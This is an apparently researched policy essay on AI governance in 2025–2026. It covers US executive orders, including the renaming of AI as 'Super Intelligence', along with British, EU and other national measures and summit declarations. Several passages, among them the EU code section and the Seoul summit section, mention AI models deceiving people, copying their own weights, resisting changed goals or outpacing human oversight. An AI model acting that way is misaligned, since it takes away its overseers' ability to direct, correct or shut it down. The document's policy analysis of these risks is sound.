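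In the same month, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, in the order where he accused Biden of trying to paralyze the industry. He wanted a single, light national framework. There is a reasonable case for one, since a developer can't easily build a different model for each state. But Congress had not passed one, and with Biden's order gone, most of the binding rules on American developers were in state laws. Removing those laws before Congress acted would have left developers with very few binding rules.

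### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He still praised his administration for "slashing" constraints on developers, but acknowledged that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations". Most of the order is about cybersecurity. Officials had 30 days to prioritize defending government networks and to form a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies would find and fix software flaws.

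The part on frontier models describes a voluntary arrangement:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, jointly design classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building would count.
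3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The scheme gives partners early access so that defenders have the model before attackers do, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both. Elsewhere in the order, Trump gave rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organizations that might need such tools. The 30 days end when the partners receive the model, so the full period before public release may be longer.

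In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's 2023 order, and gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for the voluntary framework. But Biden's category included models that could help to make weapons of mass destruction or evade human control, whereas Trump's depends on cyber abilities alone. A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would fall outside Trump's category. Trump's order does not mention AGI, superintelligence or loss of control.

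The newer order is better in one respect. Its classified tests measure what a model can do, so a small model that has learned from a larger one isn't missed just because its own training used little computation. But officials need a model to test, so they find out later, and developers can't check for themselves whether a model meets a classified threshold.

The word "safe" was also becoming acceptable again. In the order, Trump promised rapid deployment of the "best and most secure technology". The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the phrase "the best and safest tech" instead.

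### Voluntary access or a licence?

Trump added that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorized "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later clause expressly preserves their powers under other laws.

Ten days after he signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. They do not explicitly cover the release of AI models in the United States, but a company that sells access online has foreign customers from the first day, and often foreign employees, so a restriction on exports can make an ordinary launch impractical.

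*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes these events and argues that they amount to licensing in practice. It also notes that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After June, any developer invited to share a model voluntarily knew what officials could do if it refused.

The administration can reply that the order explicitly disclaims licensing, that no rule obliges a developer to apply for anything, and that using an existing security power against two models is different from making every company wait for approval. Vance kept to this position in September. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

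Lawfare has the stronger argument about the most capable models. Under a licensing system, a developer may not go ahead if the authority objects, and Anthropic could not have gone ahead over an objection. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) take the same view of current practice in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They write that the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

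But formalizing it would make a real difference. Under an ordinary licensing law, applicants know what standard they must meet, how long a decision will take and where they can appeal. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government would not disclose how its framework worked. A company therefore could not know in advance whether its model would pass, and outsiders could not tell whether officials had stopped a dangerous model or punished an unpopular company. The arrangement also works only while officials choose to use it, so a later commerce secretary could stop without repealing anything.

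Three bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Trump had set out to remove a year earlier.

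### How AI became "Super Intelligence"

The renaming had a separate origin, which Hendrix traces to the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025, when Trump complained that he could not stand the word "artificial" because the technology was "pure genius". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to consider "superior", "extreme" and "supreme". Three days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use "Super Intelligence".

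Another online vote took place before Trump signed the order. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super" over "superior", and that the order cites no other consultation.

The White House issued Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, on 29 September 2026. Agencies must write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Hendrix quotes a further instruction that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms where the policy applies. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the order does not change the wording of statutes or of existing regulations, contracts and grants.

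The legal definition stays the same, so since the day Trump signed, the term "Super Intelligence" has covered even a program that predicts when a lift will need repair.

#### What the agencies did

The next day, NIST revised a web page from 2017, which is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017, revised 2026). It describes NIST's "super intelligence efforts" as research, testing, standards and best practices. A reader who takes the term in its ordinary sense of superhuman AI might wrongly conclude from the page's date that NIST has been writing standards for such systems since 2017.

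Elsewhere the change was less consistent. Giella found that the State Department called Pax Silica, its programme on AI supply chains, its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but used "AI" four times further down the page. The Energy Department announced awards for Super Intelligence in science, but six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. Internal NASA documents and recordings obtained for *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) show senior officials pressing staff to change communications and digital systems faster, and some employees worrying about it.

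On 13 November a telecommunications failure grounded every flight in the United States. A reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether AI might be responsible. Mullin corrected the term to "SI" and said he could not rule anything out. Taken literally, his answer left open the possibility that a superintelligence had grounded the flights. Nobody seems to have taken it that way, which suggests that people were treating the new name as a slogan.

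### The definition due in November

Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a federal definition of SI and say whether it should replace the definition of AI in the statute. The deadline was 28 November 2026. As far as press reports show, no draft had become public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

This is the part of the order that could change the law, if Congress agreed. If the new definition covered the same systems as the old one, little would change except the wording of statutes. But if Congress adopted a narrower definition, perhaps limited to systems that beat people at most tasks, laws that rely on the old one could stop applying to ordinary AI. A research programme might lose its authority to fund medical image recognition, for example. Wiley's list of laws the drafters might have to adapt includes those on the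 national AI initiative and federal science funding, and NIST's mandate to develop AI standards.

Companies faced practical problems even without a new statute. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that legal definitions have not changed, but companies now face mismatched terms in their compliance programmes. A firm might have a federal contract that refers to SI, be subject to a state law that refers to AI, and have an internal policy written before either term mattered. A sentence saying that the two terms mean the same thing would solve most of this, as long as that remains true.

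Other parts of government refused to adopt the new term. Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". That would give the abbreviation two federal uses, one of them close to the old meaning.

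### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed the order hours after nearly two dozen technology leaders discussed AI risks at a White House lunch, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* (2026). Company heads also agreed that day to an accord that Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), which cites the trade paper Deadline.

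Stanciuc reports that two pages Trump posted online carried his signature and those of Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The pages had the same title as the renaming order. An executive order needs only the president's signature, so the other six added no legal force. A company that broke a "morally binding" promise would not have to answer for it in court.

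On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The Justice Department also has a Super Intelligence Task Force, which has published guidance on corporate compliance. Giella attributes the guidance to Clayton's group, though the two groups may be separate.

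Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the force had set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. This goes further than Biden's order, which asked companies for their own test results. It is also a shift for an administration that had removed "safety" from its institute's name 18 months earlier, in 2025. Congress has passed no law requiring such audits, so the deadline presumably rests on the accord or on the companies' memory of what happened in June. Its effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether anyone can act on a bad report.

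### The texts of 2016 and 2026

| | White House report, 2016 | Executive Order 14434, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the term | Machines far more intelligent than people | Everything that US law defines as AI |
| Timing | General AI at least decades away | Present already, by definition |
| Reason for the policy | The best near-term policies are the same whether or not the fears are justified | The name should match the technology's promise and progress |
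| Instructions or advice | Fund long-term research, watch for milestones | Change the wording, propose a definition |

In 2016 the White House council called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years. Halfway through that period, the president announced "a new era of Super Intelligence". The president's order doesn't contradict the council's forecast, which was about machines that match or exceed people, because the order defines its term broadly enough to include a chess program from the 1990s.

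Despite its mistakes, the council's text is more useful than the order. It gave reasons that Bill Hibbard and others could dispute, and it described what officials should look for, while the order contains nothing they can check. The order may also make the council's old recommendation harder to carry out, because government testers who conclude that a model is far more capable than people at nearly everything will need a term other than "Super Intelligence" to report this to the president.

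### A view of AI, or a label?

The administration presents the new name as a description of what the technology can do. In the order, which Giella quotes, Trump argued that frontier systems do "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and increasingly open up new discoveries. According to Stanciuc's summary, the White House fact sheet adds that the old name implies mere copying of human thought. The first claim has some merit, since by late 2026 AI had solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. The word "artificial" can also suggest an inferior substitute.

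The second claim rests on a misunderstanding of the word "artificial". The computer scientist John McCarthy chose the term "artificial intelligence" for a research proposal in 1955. "Artificial" describes where the intelligence comes from and does not limit how good it can be.

A view about capability would also have to distinguish systems that qualify from systems that don't. The order's reasons concern frontier systems, but its definition covers everything, including software that Trump himself would be unlikely to call super. The other candidate names, "supreme", "superior" and "extreme", are words of praise with no agreed technical meaning, and "super" seems to have been chosen for the same qualities. Croxton (2026), *'Super Intelligence'*, observes that "super intelligence" happened to be an existing term of art. Some of the experts in Terrill (2026), *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence'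 means for the Pentagon*, find the term more aspirational than accurate.

There is even less evidence that the new name expresses a view about risk. In giving his reasons, Trump wrote of "limitless opportunities". He did tell reporters on 4 December that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people had to be "a little bit careful", but that was two months after the order. The administration showed its concern about risk in Executive Order 14409, the action against Anthropic and the demand for auditors. The first two came before the new name and did not result from it.

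Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". One such call came in the same week as Trump's UN speech. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to prohibit artificial superintelligence, in the older sense, and pause work on advanced systems. A proposal to ban superintelligence sounds absurd once the government uses almost the same word for every AI product.

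The renaming may have had that effect without being intended to. Trump had disliked the old name since at least July 2025, well before the Sanders bill. Morales (2026), in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, reports that he believes AI has a branding problem. Hendrix connects the campaign to Trump's wish to appear dominant, and quotes his slogan "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins." The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project in 2024 had said much the same about AGI, but it meant a particular kind of machine. Trump's term also covers AI that countries already have, such as spam filters, so his race has no finishing line.

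## Britain, Europe and other governments since 2024

When American policy turned away from AI safety in early 2025, several other governments partly followed. Britain removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute, and Japan set out to be the most "AI-friendly" country in the world. But the EU and South Korea had already passed laws imposing duties on the most capable models, and those duties still took effect. By November 2026 the British prime minister was warning about losing control of AI in stronger terms than Rishi Sunak had used in 2023.

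### Britain's plan for growth

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised to seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful AI models. Its first major document on AI was about economic growth, and by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill on those developers.

Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) for the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. The OECD describes the plan as the government's central AI strategy document and reports that ministers committed to acting on all 50 recommendations. In its formal response, for example, the government agreed to expand public computing power at least twentyfold by 2030.

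Clifford expected rapid progress. Developers had trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and he thought growth would probably continue at a similar rate until 2029. He admitted that nobody could be certain what AI would look like in ten years, but argued that it was riskier to prepare too little than too much. People who worry about general AI reason in much the same way, but Clifford applied the argument mainly to the economy and concluded that Britain needed "national champions" among the companies building frontier AI.

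His plan did not discuss general AI or loss of control, though he knew about both from helping to prepare the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative. It did recommend that ministers keep funding the AI Safety Institute, which tests for some of the dangers of general AI, and quickly make clear how they would regulate frontier models.

Kyle renamed that body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and said it would not deal with freedom of speech or bias, which had been part of its founding remit. This meant less work on present social harms, although the critics of 2023 had wanted more. The institute kept its work on loss of control, and in July it launched a £15 million fund for research on aligning AI systems with people's intentions.

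### Burnham and the Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs that humans had to remain in control of AI. He was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. The White House council had listed the same problem for research in 2016.

The institute's directors had just written to Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces the passages Burnham read out. The directors wrote that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee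 and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

Sunak had called complete loss of control "most unlikely" in 2023. The directors described the danger as a possible result of what companies were already doing, though they gave no probability.

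Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails" for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
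- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The third principle is the easiest to turn into a rule, and Burnham suggested the experts might work inside the laboratories. The first is much harder. If the institute is right about current methods, no developer can guarantee control of a far more powerful system, so a strict version of it would prevent companies from building one. The announcement does not go that far. It also sets no limit on how much AI research a company may hand over to AI, although that development had alarmed Burnham.

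The compact is still a proposal. Burnham's concrete measures were domestic: a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and £500 million in the Budget to cover frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Without a breakdown, it is unclear whether testing will get more than the £100 million that Sunak's taskforce received.

Burnham asked companies to be transparent but did not require it. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned him, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report on its safety work. Burnham answered that people in the laboratories were worried and had told him that intervention was needed. Even if that is true, a company can sincerely want rules and still withhold awkward evidence, so his second guardrail will probably need to be backed by law.

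Burnham also told MPs that the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. This is a good reason to spend money on cyber defence, but people directed those attacks, so they are weak evidence about whether AI systems will escape human control.

### Europe's duties take effect

Unlike Burnham, the EU gave its officials legal powers over developers. In July 2025 the Commission published the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which independent experts had drafted. Its safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The chapter describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists deception, self-replication and resistance to changed goals among the possible causes.

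A company that signs this chapter agrees to write a safety framework, assess each model under it and send the Commission a report before release. If a model's weights leak, or the model itself copies them outside the company's control, the company has five days to report it. No European strategy before 2022 was this specific about AI systems escaping human control.

The code is voluntary, but it explains mandatory duties, so a company that refuses to sign has to show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined. The code's main weakness is that each signatory decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, although the Commission can challenge that decision.

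In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses. In May 2026 negotiators for Parliament and the member governments provisionally agreed on new dates for those rules, leaving the dates for general-purpose models unchanged.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
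| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine developers of these models |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

The EU has delayed its rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring programs that may be biased, but kept its timetable for models with systemic risk, such as those that might deceive their developers. In 2018 most governments would have chosen the opposite order. The delay probably has more to do with practical problems than with a new view of the dangers. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and the rules for those systems affect thousands of firms, while only a handful of companies build models with systemic risk.

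#### The Commission president's forecast

In a speech on the EU budget in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that people now expected AI to approach human reasoning in 2026. When the existing budget was negotiated, she said, they had expected this only around 2050. In response to a request for documents, the Commission later cited its staff's knowledge and public statements by the heads of AI companies, including Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Dozens of scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the remark.

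They had a strong case about the evidence, because British officials had warned in 2023 that people who predict the early arrival of general AI often have a commercial interest in it, and the Commission apparently did not account for this. The forecast has still held up better than its sources gave reason to expect, since AI's mathematical results of 2026 involved at least one demanding kind of human reasoning.

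The month before the speech, the Commission had used AGI as an argument for investment. In its AI Continent Action Plan, it expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI and wanted to raise €20 billion for up to five "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training such models. The plan acknowledges general AI as a goal, but the EU's measures on control come from the Act and the code.

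### France from 2024 to the Paris Call

France changed more slowly. In March 2024 a government commission led by the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, a former telecoms executive, published 25 recommendations on training, computing power, data and investment in French companies, costing about €27 billion over five years. The commission warned against excessive pessimism and optimism about AI, and none of its recommendations depended on general AI. Its report was much milder in tone than Villani's 2018 report but had similar priorities. The commission also proposed a world organization to evaluate AI systems, and in January 2025 the government linked several existing public bodies to form a national institute for AI evaluation and security.

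On 9 November 2026, France, Canada and four other governments signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

In 2024 French officials mostly asked how France could catch up, whereas the Paris Call concerns the leading developers' obligations to everyone else. But the text is weak because it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the phrase "where appropriate" lets a company decide that a particular model needs no outside test. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

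### Five other governments

South Korea has the firmest law of the five. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the accompanying decree applies the safety duties to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life and report the results to the science ministry. These duties are binding on frontier AI, but the provision does not mention AGI. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), which matters far less than bad publicity to a company that can afford such a training run. The ministry promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

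Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025 that creates a headquarters under the prime minister and requires a national plan, which the cabinet adopted that December. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law has no sanctions. Officials can collect information and publicly name developers and users who infringe human rights. The new headquarters adds to Japan's policy capacity, but the law does not address general AI, and its drafters were more worried that regulation would hold the country back.

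India's information technology ministry published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 that list loss of control among the risks of AI, alongside malicious use, bias and threats to national security. The ministry saw no need for a separate AI law and preferred responsible innovation to "cautionary restraint", other things being equal. It assigned the work on risk to an AI safety institute, which the government had announced in January, and to a new coordinating group. The guidelines' treatment of loss of control is mainly an acknowledgement, but the 2018 discussion paper had not made that danger a matter for policy.

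Singapore's newest framework for AI agents, from January 2026, advises companies to limit the tools and data that an agent can reach and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. The advice is voluntary and deals with products already on sale, so it is useful against everyday failures of control but does not address general AI. But in 2025 the government hosted researchers from several countries, including the United States and China, who agreed on research priorities for AI safety, among them ways to control very capable systems.

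Canada's proposed AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. The AI strategy for the federal public service that followed in March covers only the government's own use of AI. Canada had also opened an AI safety institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. Its 2017 strategy did not mention general AI. The government now funds research on the dangers of advanced systems, but it has no power to make developers cooperate.

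### What comparisons of many strategies can show

Reading a few texts closely cannot show how typical they are. Several research teams have compared large numbers of strategies, usually with software, but most of their methods are poorly suited to finding a rarely mentioned subject such as general AI.

For the largest comparison, the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, analysed 213 documents in 2023. They came from 54 countries and dated from 2016 onwards. The researchers used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that groups words that often occur together into "topics" and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. They had to choose the number of topics in advance, so they ran several versions of the model to check that the results were stable. The topics that stood out were transport, education, data ethics and regulation.

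LDA is good at finding what a document is mostly about. If a strategy of 20,000 words has 200 words on general AI, the model will probably absorb them into a larger topic such as research. Stimson's result is therefore good evidence that general AI was not a leading theme before 2023, but it cannot show how many governments mentioned it.

Another team combined LDA with reading by hand. It collected 41 strategies, then dropped seven that had no English text and three, including France's, that covered more than AI. Of the remaining 31, one dated from 2017, 17 from 2019 and the last three from 2021. The researchers marked every passage about what the state should do and found 13 functions, from training workers to national security, which they grouped under development, control and promotion. EU countries gave most weight to "control", which here refers to ethics and regulation rather than to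 preventing machines from escaping human control.

This sample is a useful check on the method because it includes the British strategy of 2021, which has two passages on general AI. The researchers found 11 of the 13 functions in it, more than in any other strategy. None of the 13 is about long-term risk, so they presumably counted Britain's promise of horizon scanning on AI safety under regulation or security, and the totals don't show it separately.

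In May 2025, Koundouri and colleagues at the Athens University of Economics and Business compared official documents from 11 countries and the EU, along with texts from other international bodies, and concluded that none of the countries' documents addressed AGI. They also calculated how often ten keywords appeared, including "risk", "safe" and "ethic". "Risk" made up 0.885 percent of the words in the EU's AI Act and 0.046 percent in the Chinese rules. AGI was not one of the keywords, so the finding about it is based on their reading of the documents, not on the published counts.

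That claim is too strong. The sample includes India's 2018 paper, which has a passage on general AI and superintelligence, and Russia's 2019 strategy, which lists developing "universal (strong)" AI as a purpose of research. Anyone looking only for the term "AGI" could easily miss both.

The choice of documents matters even more. For Britain, Koundouri and colleagues used Clifford's plan and a bill in the House of Lords, but not the 2021 strategy. For the United States, they used two memoranda on how agencies should use and buy AI, but not the national research plans, which had discussed general AI since 2016. For China, they used rules on chatbots and recommendation algorithms instead of the 2017 plan. The study therefore supports the narrower conclusion that someone reading these countries' current AI rules in 2025 would rarely have come across AGI, not that their governments had never considered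 it.

Bendob (2026), in *National AI Strategies and Preparedness in the Arab Countries*, examined 11 Arab states for the Arab Monetary Fund. The region's first strategy was that of the United Arab Emirates in 2018. Bendob searched the strategies for terms related to the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which scores countries on digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Those terms will not pick up general AI, so the study doesn't show whether the strategies addressed it. The study found that less prepared countries tended to have more ambitious strategies, and that promises about ethics went well beyond the means to carry them out.

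Researchers get clearer answers when they check every text for one subject. Bendob cites a UNESCO review of 56 strategies, 81 percent of which explicitly mention higher education. Reading the same 56 strategies for mentions of general AI, in their original languages, would be far more useful than another topic model.

### From Seoul to Delhi

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments went further than they had in the Bletchley Declaration. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples of such risks included help with biological and chemical weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or release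 a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

The ministers had hoped to discuss the thresholds further at the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By then France had renamed the series the AI Action Summit, and the main statement covered access, jobs, energy use and the public interest, with no thresholds or warning of catastrophic harm. About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text did not adequately address national security or give enough practical clarity on global governance. The Americans were more concerned about excessive regulation, as Vance made clear in his speech there.

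India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries and organizations endorsed its New Delhi declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration covers skills, access to computing power, science, energy efficiency and economic growth, and treats safety as one part of "trustworthy" AI. Within two years of the Seoul summit, catastrophic risk had disappeared from the main declarations and the number of signatories had roughly tripled. Poorer countries had little part in building frontier models, so they had good reason to care more about getting access to AI. Declarations that need the agreement of so many signatories also tend to leave out the issues they disagree on.

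The International AI Safety Report still covered the subject, and smaller groups of leaders took it up again. In September 2026 several heads of state issued a joint statement titled "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) was the response from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks. The Paris Call followed in November, and Burnham's proposal came three weeks later.

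Burnham has chosen a more difficult forum than Macron did. The G20 includes the United States and China, where companies build nearly all of the most capable models, and neither government signed the Paris Call. The Manchester Compact will go well beyond Bletchley if both accept independent checks on developers, but if Britain has to drop the checks to win their agreement, the result may be another declaration like the one from Delhi.

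## Which institutions drove the change

The change that began in 2023 is hard to attribute to any one group. Company heads, scientists, campaigners, donors, advisers and security officials all pressed governments within a few months of each other, and many of them knew one another. Andy Burnham's warning to MPs about losing control of AI is hard to explain for the same reason. He mentioned a letter from his own testing institute, the worries of people in the laboratories and a rise in cyberattacks, and any of these could have persuaded him.

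### What would count as evidence

Dates are the most reliable evidence, because an open letter cannot have influenced a document that officials published before it. A drafting body's membership shows who had a chance to influence the text, but not whether they did. Citations show what the drafters had read, though officials sometimes look for a citation after they have decided. Participants can explain why they acted, but few politicians will say that a lobbyist persuaded them.

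Agenda-setting theory in political science deals with why governments take up some problems and ignore others. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a government is most likely to act when officials recognize a problem, specialists have a proposal ready and the political circumstances are favourable. A shock often creates the opportunity, and people who have promoted a proposal for years then use it. If Kingdon is right, the change required both ChatGPT and the campaigners, so they are not really rival explanations, and asking whose proposals governments adopted is more useful than asking which of the two was responsible.

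Few peer-reviewed studies apply ideas like these to AI risk. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) found that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis and to a "frame" (a way of describing a problem) in which AI threatened humanity. *Governance fix?* (Ulnicane) also drew on research on framing to examine the British summit and the first responses of the G7 and the OECD to ChatGPT. Cheung's finding fits the British dates well. But ministers encountered both the new chatbots and the talk of extinction within about six months, and with only one country to study, it is hard to separate the effect of the technology from that of the people who interpreted it.

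*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares texts by MIRI, the investor Marc Andreessen and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which criticizes the whole debate about extinction. The three texts can show how much their descriptions of the future differ, but not which one officials believed.

### The company heads

On 4 May 2023 Vice-President Harris met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden joined them briefly and told them their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to AP's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* (2023). In its account of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values.

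Twenty days later, Sunak met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records a discussion of risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI* calls this the prime minister's first public acknowledgement of such a threat.

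OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part in both the London and White House meetings, so access to leaders cannot explain why only the British government wrote about existential threats. The company heads presumably approved the wording in London, whereas the White House wrote its own account. Sunak may also have been more receptive. In his October speech on superintelligence, *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, he cited the developers' warnings to explain why he was acting. This is unusually direct evidence of influence, because politicians rarely name an industry's warnings as a reason for their policy.

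Amodei also testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023. Wasil and Durgin quote him as placing existential risk at "the extreme end" of a range of problems. He also warned the committee that AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two or three years, according to Miotti's *Taking control* (2025). Biden's order that October covered biological weapons in detail and did not mention extinction, so if Amodei influenced it, he probably did so through his warning about biological attacks.

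Hassabis's case suggests that governments also choose which of a company's messages to listen to. He briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. In November 2024 he told Keir Starmer's cabinet, which was struggling with budget cuts, that AI was a solution, according to the New Statesman (2026). The magazine dates the Labour government's commitment to AI to that meeting, two months before ministers published their plan for growth.

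Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for much more than he had asked for in 2023: mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He wrote it too late to influence the American order of June 2026, and by then the government had already made his company withdraw two models. The essay might have influenced Burnham, who also suggested in November that independent experts could work inside laboratories. But Burnham's institute already tested models, and its staff could easily have thought of this without Amodei.

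### Letters, scientists and institutes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no government ordered a pause. The British white paper, which mentions existential risk once, came out within days of the letter, so the letter is unlikely to have affected it.

The letter was much more successful as publicity. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of the Swedish debate after ChatGPT, reports that long-term risks and human extinction then received much media attention. It also cites research on Britain and Canada which found that national media were often the most important influence on the public agenda. However, politicians and editors influence each other, so heavy coverage may partly reflect what ministers were already discussing.

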